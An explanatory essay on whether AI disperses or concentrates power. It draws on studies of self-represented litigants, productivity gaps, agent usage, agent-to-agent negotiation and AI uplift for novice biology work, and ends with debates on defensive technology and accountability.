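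Access to AI has already given some ordinary people more power. In November 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives released about 20,000 pages of documents from the estate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Luke Igel and Riley Walz used AI tools to build Jmail, a website where anyone can search Epstein's emails as if they were in an ordinary inbox. A newspaper would once have needed a team to do this. The same year, an American whose brother-in-law had died after a heart attack used Claude to check a $195,000 hospital bill. Claude pointed out charges that looked like duplicates, and the hospital eventually accepted $33,000. TechRadar's *I did it all with the help of AI* describes a driver who used ChatGPT to win a three-year parking dispute.

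Journalists tend to report successes, though. Someone who loses a case because of bad advice from a chatbot is less likely to make the news.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts provide better evidence, because they record whether the person bringing each case has a lawyer. In *Pro Se Automation* ("pro se" means representing oneself), Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases from 2005 to 2026. The share of cases brought without a lawyer stayed at about 11% until 2022, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. It reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, when people filed 41,490 such cases, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, finds a similar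 rise that persists after accounting for earlier trends.

Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase, but the timing fits. The growth is also concentrated in cases that rely on fairly standard documents, such as consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, where a chatbot should help most. One of the new litigants is Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google who sued with his son over universities' treatment of Asian American applicants. He speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, and he told Law360 that AI was "a game changer" (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

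As that article's title suggests, people without lawyers are filing more cases but not winning a larger share of them. This could be because AI is better at drafting a complaint than at running a case, or because it encourages people to file weak cases they would otherwise have dropped. If the second explanation is right, more people may still be winning in total.

Plaintiffs can also gain something without winning, because a company that has to pay lawyers to answer every motion may prefer to settle even a weak claim. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that self-filed employment lawsuits rose by 49% in 2025, according to a law firm that represents employers.

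AI makes legal arguments easier to produce, but the number of judges limits how much this helps ordinary people. Shah and Levy find that the new cases involve more motions, while the courts have no extra judges to hear them. Each new case therefore makes the others wait longer. Long delays usually hurt a dismissed worker more than her former employer.

### Do beginners gain more than experts?

Smith relied on early experiments in which AI helped the weakest workers most. The best known, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. The gain for novices and less skilled agents was 34% in the study's 2023 version. The best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

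The assistant seems to have learned how the best agents worked and passed this on to the rest. This helped beginners, but it also made the company less dependent on its best staff, much like the headquarters in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of cafés. When workers' skills become more equal, their employer may gain more power than any of them.

A newer trial, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI also narrows gaps between people with different amounts of education. The trial recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

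Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With AI, both groups improved and the gap shrank to 0.14, about a quarter of its former size. When participants then answered questions about the problem without AI, those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, so they had not simply let it do their thinking. But the task took about 20 minutes and required no outside knowledge, unlike a lawsuit or an investigation of a city council.

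In 2023 Smith knew of no study in which more talented people gained more from AI. There are now several, and Cruces and colleagues summarise results on both sides:

| People studied | Who gained more |
|---|---|
| 444 professionals doing writing tasks | Weaker performers |
| 758 management consultants | Weaker performers, by 43% against 17% |
| 4,867 software developers in three field experiments | Less experienced developers |
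| More than 160,000 software developers, in usage data | Experienced developers |
| Small-business owners in Kenya | Stronger performers; weaker ones lost money |
| Students in a debating competition | Stronger debaters |

The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. The Kenyan owners faced an open-ended task, because they had to decide which advice suited their business, and a bad choice cost them money. Challenging a powerful institution is usually open-ended too, so the trials with the most equalising results probably overstate how much AI equalises power.

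How much people gain from AI also depends on their skill at using it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. The best predictor of who gained most was how well they could question the model and check its answers. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict this. People who questioned and checked the model badly gained little or did worse. This is a new kind of inequality, but it may be easier to reduce than differences in schooling, because giving participants maps of the subject's main concepts made their results more equal.

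Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Knowledge of the problem made a bigger difference. Across all sessions, people who seemed new to the task succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. An accountant can therefore build accounting software without being a programmer, but someone who knows neither accounting nor programming gets much less help. Anthropic sells the product and used a model to judge both expertise and success, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

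People may also come to depend on tools they do not understand. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computing students, found that coding agents raised output and hid differences in skill, but students understood the resulting code less well and found it harder to extend. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on their own projects, though they thought it had sped them up. The tools in that trial were far less capable than today's agents, so its result is probably out of date.

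### Equal access and unequal budgets

In most of these trials, everyone who used AI had the same assistant. Outside a trial, a rich organisation can run thousands of agents at once and let them work for longer. This helps little with a task such as translating a letter, which one agent can do well enough.

A search is different. Suppose a decisive document is somewhere in a huge public archive, and each hour of an agent's work has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. A campaign group can afford 10 hours and a company can afford 1,000. If prices fall 13-fold a year, as they recently have by one estimate, and neither side's budget changes, their chances of finding it are:

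| | Campaign group | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1% | 63% |
| In one year | 12% | Almost 100% |
| In two years | 82% | Almost 100% |

Cheaper AI increases the company's advantage in the first year but removes most of it in the second, because nobody can find the document more than once. Suppose instead that only the first side to find the document benefits, as with a software flaw that one side wants to repair and the other wants to exploit. If both sides keep their current search budgets, the group will find it first only about 1% of the time, however cheap AI becomes.

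Usage is already very uneven. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents. Over four weeks in June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used it, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts and almost all of OpenAI's staff. The heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI each ran several agents at once, for a combined total of about 71 hours or more of agent work a day.

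Money explains only part of these differences. OpenAI's employees have no usage limit, yet the median employee's agents ran for only 2.5 hours a day. Someone has to think of useful work for agents and check the results. Organisations can spread this supervision over many employees, and they have more files and repetitive work to delegate. Johnston and colleagues also find that reusable instructions, which make delegation easier, are spreading among individual users. The gap may therefore narrow as individuals learn to delegate, though organisations are learning too.

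### When agents bargain with each other

If AI agents negotiate for people, differences between models can affect how much those people pay. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in an office market, without consulting them. In two of the market's four versions, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

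For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. The people with Haiku didn't notice. They rated their deals as no less fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, which suggests that using an agent may make a person's bargaining skill matter less and the quality of the model matter more.

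The participants were colleagues trading cheap items, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other markets. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models by having them bargain over real products such as cars and electronics. Stronger models generally got better deals, and buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's. If this holds more widely, a shop would gain more from a better agent than its customers would.

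However, the strongest model does not always win. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Replacing a buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' models. The largest influence on the split was how patient each agent's instructions told it to be, which costs nothing to change. The weakest models also agreed to deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, but a simple automatic check could prevent this.

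A negotiation doesn't use much compute, so most people could probably afford to use the best model when they buy a house or a car. They are more likely to be at a disadvantage in small, everyday deals, where a customer might use a free AI agent while the company has tuned its own over millions of sales.

### If AI also spreads the ability to destroy

People may also use expert skills to kill. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Cities could not have survived for long, because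 some people would have done it.

The risk rises quickly with the number of people who have such an ability. Suppose each of them has a one in a million chance of using it in a given year:

- If 10,000 people have it, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1%.
- If a million people have it, the chance is 63%.
- If ten million people have it, an attack is almost certain.

The police would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts to bring the risk for a million people back down to 1%. Governments would want to watch everyone much more closely to find such rare attackers before they act, even though a 99% accurate test would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real attacker. Bostrom imagined that everyone might have to wear a device with cameras and microphones, while AI searched the recordings for signs of danger. He didn't recommend building this now and accepted that it could help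 a tyrant stay in power.

Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might end the centralised police state. On Bostrom's argument, such a bomb could instead make people demand one. If surveillance is the only defence that works, a technology that gives many people destructive power may concentrate political power.

It is uncertain whether AI is creating such a technology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of the question in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5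 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. They ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. AI users got further through the individual steps. More of them grew cells successfully (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), but this difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

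This is only modestly reassuring. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later estimated a 1.4-fold improvement for a typical task, with a plausible range from a slight reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The models are also more than a year old. But a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and obtain materials, both of which the trial provided.

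AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Together, the two studies suggest that AI has spread the knowledge faster than the practical skill. Better instructions, or laboratories that carry out experiments automatically, could reduce that difference.

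### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence and don't need a central controller. He proposed this as a way to avoid choosing between catastrophe and total surveillance, and called it "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples include better ventilation and air filters against airborne disease, software that mathematicians can prove secure, and tools that let people judge online claims without one authority deciding what is true.

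Defence can reduce risk as much as policing does. If clean air, early detection and fast vaccines made 99 of every 100 attacks fail, the annual risk in the example would again fall from 63% to 1%, without anyone having to identify the attackers. Air filters also protect people from natural diseases, and they can't be used to monitor what people say.

Buterin's proposal could fail if defences arrive too late or cost too much. Defenders have to equip millions of buildings, and an attacker can target any they miss. Some defences also need central organisation, such as a programme to vaccinate a whole country. Buterin has accepted that decentralised defence might not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. He wanted several international bodies to share control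 of this power, but it would still be extremely centralised.

### Who answers for dispersed power?

Spreading control can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If someone uses a hosted model to commit fraud, its developer can close the account, keep records for the police and answer to a court. If thousands of people run their own altered copies of an open-weight model, a victim may never find out whose copy was used.

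Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* objects more broadly to proposals that communities should own and govern AI themselves. It is often unclear who belongs to the community that an AI system affects, and community meetings may mostly attract activists and professionals. Someone also has to pay for the computers and settle disputes between communities. A small, organised group could take control of a local AI project as easily as a company could, with fewer outsiders watching.

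The essay recommends that whoever holds power should answer to several authorities at once. For example, a medical licensing body could refuse to approve an unsafe AI tool, an insurer could charge more to doctors who misuse it, and a hospital could decline to buy it. None of them would control AI as a whole, but a developer would have to satisfy them all. Cosmos Institute admits that this would not change who owns the frontier models. Having several authorities might still give a patient somewhere to complain, which owning a copy of a model would not.

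Professional bodies have interests of their own, though. A bar association that banned AI legal advice would protect some people from bad advice, but it would also protect its own members from competition and take a cheap source of help away from people who now go to court without a lawyer.
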